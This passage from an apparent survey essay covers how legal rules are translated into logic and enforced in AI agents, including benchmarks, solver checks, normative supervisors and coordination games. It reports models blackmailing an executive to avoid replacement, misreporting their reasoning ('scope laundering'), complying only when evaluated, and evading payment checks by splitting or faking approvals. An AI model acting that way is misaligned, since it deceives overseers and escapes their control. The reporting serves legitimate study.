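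Two rows for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, point in opposite directions:

| Hard subset | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Writing code didn't help the model with baggage fees until it saw examples. Every baggage case uses the same airline policy, so a worked example probably already contains much of the encoding the model needs. OpenAI's o3 improved in the same way, from 18.5 without examples to 90.8 with them.

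The tax row probably makes code look worse than it is. To find hard cases, Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on every task, always in Prolog, and selected tasks where at least one run failed. People then removed noisy or ambiguous ones. The hard subsets therefore contain cases that are hard to solve in Prolog but not necessarily hard to answer directly. On yes-or-no tasks, a program that doesn't run also counts as a wrong answer, which is how a score can fall so far below 50.

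No method did best on every task. On housing law, all eight general-purpose models did better with code than without, despite the bias in the selection, but the best score was only 46.8. On tax amounts, the best score was 45.8, from a coding model (GPT-5.2-Codex) working without examples. The subsets are small, and the margins of error on the tax tasks are often around 15 points either way, so most of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

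### How the programs fail

Many of the errors came from programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Models failed to produce a usable answer more often when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly, but their direct answers were wrong more often. For an agent, a crash is better than a wrong answer, because the agent can stop and ask someone.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, about 97 per cent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, even when the models were given examples. For tax amounts, 42 per cent came from encoding the facts wrongly (a person's filing status, for instance), 31 per cent from applying the wrong rule, 22 per cent from the calculation and 6 per cent from ordinary programming bugs. Immigration appeals were the exception, with bugs causing about 42 per cent of errors.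 In most of the other cases, a solver would have reported no error.

Training helped unevenly. Dou and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on correct programs and then with reinforcement learning. With examples in the prompt, its baggage score rose from 15.9 to 60.4, but its score on tax amounts stayed below 10 whatever they tried. The reward may be part of the reason:

```
program runs, right answer       1
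program does not run             up to 0.2, for using the same
                                 predicates as the reference program
program runs, wrong answer       0
```

A program that fails to run can therefore score higher than one that runs but gives the wrong answer. A program that misreads the statute but reaches the right figure by luck gets full marks.

### Newer results

The best-known models in DeonticBench date from 2025. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method on the benchmark's hard subsets two months after DeonticBench. The model searched a file containing the statute with ordinary command-line tools and could run Python for the arithmetic. On tax amounts, GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent with this method, up from 30 per cent when it read the whole statute in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36 to 54 per cent.

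Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from 2026, fell from 34 to 11 per cent, and every open model scored close to zero on baggage fees. Some of them used about four times as much text as the stronger models. Tasks not finished within ten minutes were marked wrong, so the open models' scores may partly reflect slowness.

These figures don't show what the strongest models can do now, because the proprietary models were from 2025 and OpenAI's ran with reasoning set to "none". The gains also came from finding the right passage and calculating correctly, neither of which guarantees a faithful translation into logic.

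### Do models understand words of duty?

To translate a statute into deontic logic, a model has to identify a duty and infer what follows from it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning about duties with epistemic reasoning, which is about what is certain or possible. The two have the same basic structure. "It is obligatory" implies "it is permitted", just as "it is certain" implies "it is possible".

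Without examples, GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged 84 per cent of one-step inferences about duties and 94 per cent of those about certainty. On inferences with two premises, it did better on duties (78 per cent) than on certainty (63 per cent). The one-step comparison isn't quite fair, because the duty questions included three patterns about "or" that had no counterpart in the certainty questions. One was Ross's inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues marked models wrong for accepting it, although it is valid in standard deontic logic.

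The models also had trouble inferring permission from obligation, though they tended to accept the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording explains some of this. GPT-4o did not infer that people who must look after their health "can choose to" do so, which is sensible because "can choose to" suggests that they are free not to.

GPT-4o got 94 per cent of one-step duty questions right when their content fitted common sense, but only 72 per cent when it didn't. This result is more worrying for legal work because statutes and courts often depart from common sense, as when the English court counted a chicken coop as a vehicle.

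Single words can mislead models too. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" or "should" to sentences about everyday situations that create no real obligation. GPT-4o classed 2 per cent of the original sentences as deontic (expressing a duty) and 98 per cent of the altered ones. That question is partly about grammar, because "you must take an umbrella" is arguably a deontic sentence. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked directly about obligation, and it was much weaker in people. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding the words raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

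The opposite error may matter more for statutes. When sentences described duties without such a word, people gave them an average of 3.1 and GPT-4o gave them 0.3. Clause 1 of the park bylaw, for example, creates a duty with "no one may". A model that relies on "must" could mistake advice for law and miss duties in the law itself. Park and colleagues report that giving models labelled examples with worked reasoning reduces the bias.

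"Not" and "if" cause trouble as well. In the NLL2FR proceedings, Steffes and Sasdelli describe a lawyer who asks a judge whether being at the crime scene implies guilt. The judge says no. Let s mean that the client was at the scene and g that the client is guilty. GPT-5 and two other systems all translated the judge's answer like this:

```
1. ¬(s → g)          "it is not the case that s implies g"
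2. s ∧ ¬g            from 1, by ordinary logic
3. ¬g                from 2
```

An "if" statement in this logic is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The formula therefore has the judge declaring the client innocent, when the judge only declined to infer guilt. Every step after the first is valid, and a solver would confirm the proof. GPT-5 noted that the judge hadn't really meant this but gave the formula anyway, even when the prompt told it to take special care with negated implications. The study used only four dialogues, so it can't show how common the problem is.

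### Changing the target logic

Some of these errors may depend on which logic the model has to write in. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate each of 103 short arguments, many about medical ethics, into four logics. A proof program then checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model could revise the argument up to three times.

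GPT-4o did best with KD, which is essentially standard deontic logic, and ended with a valid proof in 78 per cent of cases. First-order logic, which has no built-in symbols for duty, led to fewer malformed formulas but also fewer valid proofs overall, though it gave the best results on everyday reasoning. Two other deontic logics, which are more elaborate and designed for duties that arise after a breach, led to more malformed formulas, so a logic that suits the law better can be harder for a model to write.

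A proof in this test can be valid without being faithful, because the model could add premises until the proof worked. In one case, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. To fill a gap in the proof, GPT-4o added that when a refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence". Many doctors would agree with that premise, but it decides the case. With a statute, the same procedure could add a rule that no legislature passed.

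The prompt also affects accuracy. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, translated traffic rules into Prolog. A prompt that led the model through four stages, from identifying who does what to writing the final rule, got 75 per cent of the rules right, compared with 60 per cent for direct translation. Rewriting the rules first in Logical English, a restricted form of English meant for computers, got 55 per cent right.

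### When the model overrules its own logic

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) separated translation from the reasoning that follows. Five models translated clauses from real confidentiality agreements, and a claim about each clause, into logic. The task was to decide whether the clause implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The solver Z3 tests for implication by checking whether the clause could be true while the claim is false. If that is impossible, the clause implies the claim.

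Z3 classified the claims using each model's formulas, and then the model classified the same claims itself. All five models scored higher than Z3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, scored 83.0 per cent, while Z3 scored 74.5 per cent using Claude's translations.

Despite this, there is still a reason to keep the solver. If the Z3 code is correct, the solver's answer is what the formulas imply, so a model that gives a different answer has departed from its own translation. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", meaning that the model presents a conclusion as the result of formal reasoning it never carried out, and they found it in all five models. The conclusion is often right, perhaps because the model is relying on the original English, but the formulas no longer explain it, so someone auditing an agent would be checking reasons the agent hadn't used.

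The solver did prevent many unfounded conclusions. When Claude answered from the English alone, it wrongly marked a claim as following in 20 per cent of all examples, against 4 per cent with Z3. But for some models, using the solver also meant missing more valid inferences. With DeepSeek's translations, Z3 missed them in 21.5 per cent of examples, against 9.8 per cent when DeepSeek answered from the English.

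Part of the difficulty is deciding which inferences are valid. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, and 71 claims originally labelled as valid no longer followed. In one example, a clause let a company use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it, and the claim was that the company could use it only for purposes "stated in the Agreement". This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which a lawyer might well assume. A faithful encoding must include the assumptions that the law allows and no others, but people disagree about which those are. Two annotators gave the same label 81 per cent of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim followed or needed a further assumption.

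### Why success in mathematics doesn't carry over

AI systems now prove hard theorems, and proof checkers such as Lean confirm every step. In both mathematics and law, a checker can certify that a conclusion follows from statements in a formal language. But the hardest part of the work differs between the two fields, so success in mathematics may not carry over to law.

A mathematical proof may run to thousands of lines, but the theorem often takes only a few, using definitions that mathematicians already share. Checking that those few lines express the intended theorem is still necessary, but it is usually a small part of the work. In the park example, the proof is trivial, and the whole dispute is about whether the encoding should include `c4`, the line that classifies the robot as a vehicle. Nothing certifies that an encoding matches the law, and where the bylaw supports two readings,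 it has no single meaning for the encoding to match.

Translation errors also limit what models can learn from a checker. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training legal AI with formally verified law as the reward. A language model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, and a small trusted program would check the results. The proposal treats translation as a random process whose results can vary between runs. If a faulty translation passes the check, training will reward conclusions that follow from the fault.

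### Partial remedies

One remedy is to produce several encodings independently and compare them. If A and B are two definitions of "vehicle", a solver can look for a case that satisfies this formula:

`(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)`

Suppose A covers motorised things that move on land and B covers machines that people ride. The solver will return a motorised thing that nobody rides, which describes the delivery robot, and a person can then decide how to handle it. Unlike a count of shared rules, this test passes any two encodings that always give the same answer. It works for formulas that a solver can fully check, but no general method can do this for every pair of Prolog programs. *Closing the Loop* reports that researchers outside law have reached 99 per cent soundness by cross-checking translations this way.

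Comparing translations may work less well for law, because it finds only mistakes that the translators don't share. In the NLL2FR proceedings, van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging use an article adapted from the Polish criminal code that punishes anyone who drives "under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat". The threat requirement could apply to everyone the article covers, or only to people who took intoxicating substances. ChatGPT chose the first reading in all ten runs, and further prompting didn't produce the second. Ten matching encodings would have looked like strong evidence that the article was clear. Using different models should help, and so should telling each translator to defend a different reading.

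Test cases are another remedy, but passing one case is weak evidence that a translation is correct. Dou and colleagues had o3 write the reference programs for DeonticBench and kept a program only if it ran and gave the known answer, with a second attempt allowed. With two attempts, random guessing would pass a yes-or-no question three times out of four. o3 also translated the statute afresh for each task, so no encoding was tested on a second case. An encoding that many cases share is much easier to test, because random guessing would pass ten yes-or-no cases only about once in a thousand tries.

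Experts can check for faults that tests miss. Dou and colleagues had people check whether a sample of the programs included every relevant condition and recorded the facts accurately, but didn't measure how many faults these reviewers overlooked. That number could be large, given that the law students certified faulty Catala code.

These checks are most practical when people encode a law once and reuse it. The tax cases in DeonticBench come from an older dataset that included the statute in Prolog, which Dou and colleagues removed to make the test more realistic. The maker of a delivery robot could encode the park bylaw in the same way and have a lawyer review it line by line. The language model would then only have to describe each new situation in the bylaw's terms. That would prevent most of the wrong-rule errors, but not the wrong facts that caused 42 per cent of the errors on tax amounts.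 For example, the robot would still have to recognise when an ambulance is answering a call.

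## How are legal rules built into agents that act?

The delivery robot may still drive through the park gate after a lawyer has approved every line of the encoded bylaw, because nothing yet connects the encoding to what the robot does. The robot's maker can connect them in four places. It can penalise breaches during training. It can put the law in the robot's instructions or let the robot look it up. It can have the planner, the software that chooses a route, discard any plan that breaks a rule. Or it can have a separate program check each action just before the robot takes it.

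| Where the rule enters | What it guarantees | What it costs | When the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A tendency to comply, with no promise about any single case | Retraining when the law changes | The agent generalises from whatever its trainers penalised |
| Instructions or retrieved law | Nothing, since the model can misread or ignore the text | Very little, because new text is enough | The model chooses a reading each time, perhaps a different one |
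| The planner's constraints | No plan that breaks an encoded rule, if the facts are right | An encoding, and paralysis when every plan breaks a rule | The encoder's reading applies everywhere |
| A check before each action | No action classed as a breach while a lawful one is available | An encoding, and computing time at every step | The encoder's reading applies, unless the check stops to ask someone |

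Writing legal rules into an agent's instructions takes the least work, but there is evidence against relying on instructions alone. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites stress tests in which Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicitly prohibiting such behavior in the instructions made it less common but didn't stop it.

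Keeping the rules separate from the rest of the software helps a manufacturer that sells the same car in France, Australia and the United States. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) does this by giving the rules to the car's decision-making software as advice. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) want the car to load the local law itself. A language model would help turn a statute into a series of legal questions, and a Bayesian network, which calculates with probabilities, would use the answers to reach a decision. Their example is a section of the California Vehicle Code that determines whether an autonomous car may start its engine. This is only a proof of principle, and the translation errors described earlier could occur when the statute is turned into questions.

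### Penalties during training

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, train agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. They describe each breach in a logic of time and attach a penalty to it. In that logic, ♢ means "at some point" and U means "until", so a breach of the duty to remove a vehicle from the park could be:

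`♢(enter ∧ (¬remove U ten_minutes))`

At some point a vehicle enters, and nobody removes it within ten minutes. Unlike the earlier encoding of the bylaw, this one can express "at once", but somebody has to replace the phrase with a number.

Rewarding compliance differs from penalising breaches because an agent technically complies with a rule even when the rule doesn't apply to it. An agent rewarded for compliance can therefore collect rewards by dragging out its task.

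Training with penalties can also produce an AI henchman that breaks a rule whenever the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. An earlier version of the method calculated penalties large enough to enforce a strict ranking of norms. But when some risk of breaking the top norm is unavoidable, the agent ignores the lesser norms and its own task to reduce that risk slightly. A delivery robot trained this way, for example, might never leave the depot. Neufeld and colleagues now search for penalties that produce acceptable behaviour overall, so that a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one.

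*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* avoids some of this tuning by treating compliance as a separate objective from the task. During training, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic determines which actions to penalize. The paper reports that the method works whatever the size of the penalty. However, the agent still learns a policy that nobody can inspect line by line.

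### Overtaking in Queensland

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded the Australian state's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Rule 140 bans overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In the notation used for the park bylaw, it becomes:

```
r140:     ⇒O ¬overtake
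r140exc:  clear_view, can_safely_overtake ⇒P overtake

r140exc > r140
```

The logic does not define "clear view" or "safely". A driving simulator reports the vehicle's position, speed and surroundings every 0.05 seconds, and a set of 694 predefined queries turns those readings into facts that are either true or false. Formulas from traffic research supply the thresholds. If the calculated safe distance is 10 metres, then 11 metres is safe and 9 is not. The rules that a lawyer would review are therefore fairly short, and most of the interpretation is in the queries.

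To test the system, the team designed 40 overtaking manoeuvres and showed videos of them to 32 licensed drivers, eight of whom were driving instructors. The drivers agreed with the system about whether a manoeuvre was legal roughly 85 per cent of the time in clear cases and 59 per cent of the time in borderline cases, where the distances were close to the thresholds.

Bhuiyan and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. They may be right, but random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on those cases, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the thresholds are in the right place. The participants were also an imperfect standard, because some of them, including instructors, wrongly thought that overtaking on the left was always illegal in Queensland.

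The test also checked overall verdicts, and such a check can miss errors in particular rules. Rule 141 allows a driver to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. In the encoding the team printed in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), this exception requires the driver to be able to pass safely "in a marked lane". Rule 141 itself requires a marked lane only in a different exception, for multi-lane roads. As printed, the program would forbid a safe and lawful pass on a road with no lane markings.

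The system simulates a manoeuvre, then classes it as illegal if any reading from the simulation is illegal. In one example, an 11.1-second pass produced 222 readings, and the system classed the pass as illegal because the vehicle did not keep a safe distance from an approaching car in one of them.

This leaves the system no good way to handle an unavoidable breach. Suppose an oncoming car appears when the vehicle is halfway past a slower one. The vehicle can no longer overtake safely, so rule 140 forbids it to continue, but the encoding of rule 144 forbids it to return to its lane until it is far enough ahead. Both options are illegal, and the system has no way to rank them. The published tests don't include such a case. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke observe that automated cars sometimes have to breach a rule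 in a critical manoeuvre, and propose encoding exceptions for this.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, includes a procedure for cases where the agent cannot avoid breaking a rule. Their agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man, moving through a maze to eat pellets while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, it can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts. The rule lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370, so an agent trained to maximise its score has a strong incentive to break it.

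The supervisor is a separate program that runs while the trained agent plays. At every step, it receives the agent's position and possible moves and translates them into defeasible deontic logic. The theorem prover SPINdle then works out which moves the rules forbid, and the agent picks the move it rates highest from those that remain. Changing a rule doesn't require retraining, and the proof shows why the supervisor removed a move.

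The agent has no concept of eating. It knows only locations and five actions (north, south, east, west and stop), so the researchers had to define "eat" in those terms. Simplified, the rules for moving north are:

```
⇒O ¬eat_ghost
ghost_scared, ghost_in_north_range, O ¬eat_ghost ⇒O ¬north
```

A ghost is in range if it is at most one cell away from the cell that Pac-Man would enter. The ghost might move away and not be eaten, but the supervisor treats any move that could reasonably lead to a breach as a breach. This is a cautious reading of "eat", which the researchers chose openly. A word such as "vehicle" would also need an explicit interpretation, and there would be far more to dispute about it.

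If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor picks the lesser evil with this score:

`score = rules applied − rules defeated`

It assumes in turn that each move is obligatory, and scores the move by counting the rules that SPINdle applied and the rules that the assumption defeated. It then selects the move with the highest score.

Counting breaches is better than freezing, but it gives every rule the same weight. Suppose a robot must either cross a flower bed, which breaks two minor rules, or block an ambulance, which breaks one. If nothing else differs, the flower bed would score −2 and the ambulance −1, so the robot would block the ambulance. The count also depends on how the rules are drafted. The coders who worked on the Australian Copyright Act wrote the same provision either as one rule or as a rule with an exception, and such a difference could change which breach the robot commits.

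Neufeld and colleagues also tried a "vegetarian" version, in which the agent may eat one colour of ghost but not the other. They achieved full compliance by adding norms they found using the supervisor's log. Extra norms help because a filter that looks only one move ahead can let the agent reach a position where every move is a breach. The delivery robot has the same problem if its first lawful step leads onto a one-way path into the park.

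### Checking what a language model does

A language-model agent usually acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to send an email, say, or make a payment. A program placed between the model and its tools can check each request as the supervisor checks a move in Pac-Man. A company policy on payments might work like this:

```
policy:   amount_over_500, ¬manager_approved ⇒O ¬send_payment
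request:  send_payment(to: lunchco, amount: 900)
facts:    amount_over_500, ¬manager_approved
result:   blocked
```

The check gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the model's reasons for the payment are. It works well for rules about amounts, recipients and approvals, which appear in the request or in company records. A ban on fraud is much harder to check, because the same payment can be honest or fraudulent depending on what the agent told the other side.

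An agent could also get around the policy by sending two payments of 450 dollars. A check that considers each request separately would allow both. The engineer can add a rule about daily totals, but then the agent can split the payment across two days. At some point the policy needs a rule against evasion, and a person or a program has to judge what counts as evasion. When a term is vague, it is often sensible to hold the request and ask a person, but this is only practical if it doesn't happen too often.

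### Breaking a rule on purpose

All these designs treat breaking a rule as a failure, but sometimes it is the right thing to do. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. If its maker had made "obey the owner" a hard constraint, the dog would have led its owner into the road.

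The paper argues that nobody can write rules in advance that fit every situation outside a small, controlled environment. An agent therefore needs to recognise a norm as a norm and still be able to break it. The institution that enforces the norms then has to work out why the agent did so. The paper distinguishes four types of deliberate violation:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | Sanction it, and review the monitoring |
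| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Record the breach, but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned breastfeeding images to get a platform's rule changed | Sanction them, and log the case as a reason to review the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | Sanction it, and exclude it from any review of the rule |

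Waiving the sanction leaves the breach on the record, so people can later check whether too many taxis are claiming emergencies. If the claimed emergency is unrelated to the breach, or reliable evidence contradicts it, the sanction stands and the breach counts as direct disobedience.

The paper also models how an agent might decide, by comparing its options in pairs and adding up the reasons for and against each. In the example about banned images, open protest gets 8 points for and 3 against, while obeying the rule gets 4 for and 5 against, so the agent protests. The numbers are invented for illustration, and reducing a single weight by one point could make obedience acceptable as well.

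A more serious problem is that the reasons can include the expected sanction and the chance of getting caught. An agent that weighs these can speed for a dying passenger, but it can also speed because the road is empty and nobody is watching. Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested their design on real agents, and they rely on the institution to separate good reasons from bad ones afterwards. It would be safer for a law-following agent to exclude the chance of detection from its calculation. Many legal systems also excuse some breaches that prevent a greater harm, so the taxi with the sick passenger may need a better encoding of the law's own exceptions rather than a general ability to disobey the law.

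### Asking models why they obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people about why they obey the law and compared four explanations: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of others, and a sense of obligation to obey. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt adapted the survey for nine AI models in *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (2026). They ran three studies, according to the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026).

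In the first, the models answered as if they were human respondents. Their attitudes were broadly similar to those of Tyler's average respondent, except that they differed sharply from one another on the obligation to obey. In the second, giving a model a race, gender or other background changed its answers considerably and sometimes reproduced stereotypes. In the third, the models answered as themselves, about tasks that AI models can perform. All reported near-complete compliance, but some expressed a strong sense of obligation while others were more neutral.

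These answers are self-reports and should be kept separate from evidence of how models behave. If every model reports that it almost always complies, the reports can't help anyone choose between models. In Anthropic's stress tests, some models acknowledged an ethical prohibition in their reasoning and then broke it. Human respondents can also give flattering answers about themselves, but training may have directly rewarded a model for doing so.

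Researchers could still test whether models that express a stronger obligation also break fewer rules when they act, especially when a breach would go unpunished. The second study suggests also testing the effect of personas, which companies routinely give their agents. If a persona in the prompt changes a model's stated attitude to law, it might also change the model's conduct.

### Rules that nobody meant to enforce perfectly

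*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection that automated compliance would apply every rule strictly, although legislators write some rules assuming that officials will enforce them selectively. Drivers who support speed limits, for example, would still resent a fine for every second above the limit. If software applied European data protection law to every website all the time, rarely enforced provisions could have effects that nobody intended. The Queensland system shows how easily this happens, since no police officer would stop a driver over a twentieth of a second.

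One reply is that a car that refuses to speed is complying with the law, not enforcing it, because it doesn't fine anybody. This is true, but a passenger who can't get the car to go slightly over the limit may not care about the difference.

A better reply, from the workshop report, is that agents probably shouldn't obey many laws "perfectly". It is then hard to decide how much slack to allow under each law, and a company that decides this for its own fleet has an obvious interest in being generous. The case for strictness is stronger when the agent works for a government. Immunity rules, the prospect of pardons and limited resources already make it hard to hold officials to account in court, and an AI agent doesn't fear prison or disgrace as an official might.

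### The letter or the spirit

Another question in the workshop report is whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist. Hernandez Delgado argues that both choices fail. An agent that optimises for the letter of the law will look for the nearest action that the wording doesn't forbid, such as making two payments of 450 dollars. An agent that follows the spirit has to infer what the law is for, which requires moral and social judgement. This brings back the disputes over human values that law, as an easier target, was supposed to avoid.

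The first half of this argument is convincing. The second goes too far, because a purposivist judge asks what the lawmakers wanted, and the answer can differ from what the judge would prefer. Debates, earlier statutes and precedents all limit the answer. These limits are weak when nobody recorded a purpose, as with the park bylaw, so the objection is a serious one in those cases.

An agent could also use different methods for different areas of law, reading criminal statutes narrowly and consumer protection statutes broadly, as many courts do. And it can often choose an action that is lawful on either reading, like the robot that goes around the park. This caution has a downside, which for the robot is a longer trip.

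### Compliance for show

Hernandez Delgado worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only when it believes someone is testing it. In one study the paper cites, researchers compared how 25 models behaved when they appeared to be under evaluation and when they appeared to be in real use. Five, including Claude 3 Opus, were more willing to produce harmful output in one setting than in the other. These models are old now, but the difficulty for regulators is general, because a certificate issued before release could describe only how the agent behaves during certification.

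More encouragingly, in a study of 322 requests that would violate the laws of war, most of the eight models tested refused more than 90 per cent of the time. But the requests were blatant, and Hernandez Delgado doesn't expect the results to carry over automatically to long tasks or disguised requests.

The paper proposes three remedies. A benchmark would test whether an agent still refuses unlawful requests under pressure, over several turns and with real tools. It would also count the lawful requests the agent wrongly refuses. Training data could include many examples of law-abiding AI systems, so that the model comes to treat lawful conduct as part of its identity. Monitoring would continue after release, and the agent could be restricted or shut down. The training proposal is speculative, as the paper acknowledges, and its failure might look the same as success.

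Monitoring is the most promising of the three because it doesn't rely on the agent to comply willingly. As Hernandez Delgado points out, legal systems plan for breaches rather than assuming that all citizens obey the law. The supervisor in Pac-Man likewise removes forbidden moves whatever the agent has learned to do, but it gets the ghosts' positions from the game, not from the agent. If a language-model agent could fill in `manager_approved` itself, one that only pretends to comply could enter a false approval, so the check has to read the approval from the manager's own records.

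## How could shared rules of interpretation help many agents coordinate?

So far, only the delivery robot has had to interpret the bylaw. Suppose the council now puts an AI agent in charge of the park gate. If the robot's agent reads "vehicle" narrowly and the gate agent reads it broadly, the robot will drive up to a locked gate and the lunch will be late, even though both readings are defensible.

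### Why joint punishment needs a public rule

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models how people who disagree about right and wrong can keep order without police. One seller deals with two buyers, A and B, who pay in advance in every round. Occasionally, the seller can save money by delivering something that a buyer will consider a breach. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for a round.

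Some invented numbers, put into the inequalities from Hadfield and Weingast's 2011 draft, show the problem. The price is 100 dollars, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and everyone values the next round's money at 90 per cent of this round's:

```
seller's gain from cheating one buyer    55
loss if one buyer boycotts               0.9 × 45 = 40.5
loss if both buyers boycott              0.9 × 90 = 81
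```

Only a joint boycott deters the seller, so A has to help punish wrongs done to B even though A doesn't care what happens to B.

The buyers also judge deliveries by private standards. A delay that one buyer would hardly notice may ruin another that keeps no stock. The seller can't predict what will provoke a boycott, and neither buyer knows when to join one.

The solution in the model is a public institution, such as a merchants' guild, the village elders or a supreme court, that classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. The institution cannot punish anyone, but both buyers boycott the seller whenever it classifies a delivery as wrongful. The seller can predict this and so avoids such deliveries.

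Each buyer has to gain enough from this arrangement to take part. Suppose that a proper delivery is worth 150 dollars to B, and that the seller gets a chance to cheat B in a fifth of rounds. With no deterrence, B earns an average of 20 dollars a round (0.8 × 150 − 100), so a boycott costs B 20 dollars. Let r be the share of B's complaints that the institution would recognise. Deterrence then saves B 30r dollars in every later round, which is worth 270r dollars today. The boycott pays if 270r is more than 20, which means r must be above about 0.074. B should therefore support the institution even if it would reject twelve out of every thirteen complaints B makes. The threshold rises if B cares less about the future or doubts that A will join in.

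B also needs a reason to carry out the threat once the seller has cheated, since a boycott can't undo the loss. If A and the seller see B keep buying, they will conclude that the institution no longer serves B and stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller will go back to cheating.

For all this to work, the institution needs certain features, most of which legal philosophers had already listed as marks of the rule of law. An encoding of the law could supply some of them:

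| Feature | Why the model needs it | Could an encoding supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Buyers must predict rulings on new cases | Yes, for cases that fit its terms |
| Stable rules that apply to future conduct | A boycott today pays off only under later rulings | Yes, if someone controls the updates |
| Rules applied as announced | Predictions fail otherwise | Mostly, though users can enter the facts differently |
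| Coverage of everyone whose help is needed | A buyer whom the rules ignore won't join a boycott | Only if its authors include everyone |
| One clear answer per case | Buyers must punish the same acts | Yes, but a rival encoding may give another answer |
| Impersonal reasoning | The answer must not depend on who applies the rule | Yes |
| Neutrality | An interested party's rulings are hard to predict | No, this depends on who writes and maintains it |
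| Openness to argument | Buyers must be able to explain their circumstances | No, someone has to hear them |
| One authority to fill gaps | Rules alone can leave several answers | No |

The fourth row guarantees only limited fairness. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if members of an elite can enforce the rules without help, the rules may ignore wrongs done to peasants. In a network of delivery and gate agents, pedestrians could be in the peasants' position, because the agents don't need their help to enforce the rules.

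### The delivery agent and the gate agent

The same need for a common rule arises when nobody has done anything wrong and the agents only have to fit their actions together. Suppose that the delivery agent and the gate agent must each choose a reading of "vehicle" before the robot sets out. Under the narrow reading, the robot may enter, so the delivery agent sends it to the gate and the gate agent reserves a time for it. Under the broad reading, the robot goes around the park and the gate stays shut. In each cell below, the first number is the delivery agent's payoff and the second is the gate agent's:

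| | Gate agent: narrow | Gate agent: broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Delivery agent: narrow** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Delivery agent: broad** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Narrow–narrow is an equilibrium because either agent would lose by switching. Broad–broad is also an equilibrium. If the delivery agent switched to narrow, the robot would find the gate locked and its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If the gate agent switched, it would reserve a time for a robot that never came.

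In another equilibrium, both agents choose at random. The delivery agent picks the narrow reading a third of the time and the gate agent picks it half the time, so their readings clash in half of all cases.

Both agents do best when they both read the word narrowly, but preferring that outcome isn't enough to bring it about. The delivery agent should send the robot to the gate only if it thinks the gate agent is at least 50 per cent likely to read the word narrowly. Otherwise, it will send the robot around.

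A ruling can remove those doubts. Suppose a court holds that delivery robots are vehicles. Both agents think the court misread the bylaw, and both would earn more under the narrow reading. But each now expects the other to follow the ruling, so each expects to get 2 by following it and 0 by refusing. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention similarly, as a pattern of behaviour that each person is better off following if everyone else does.

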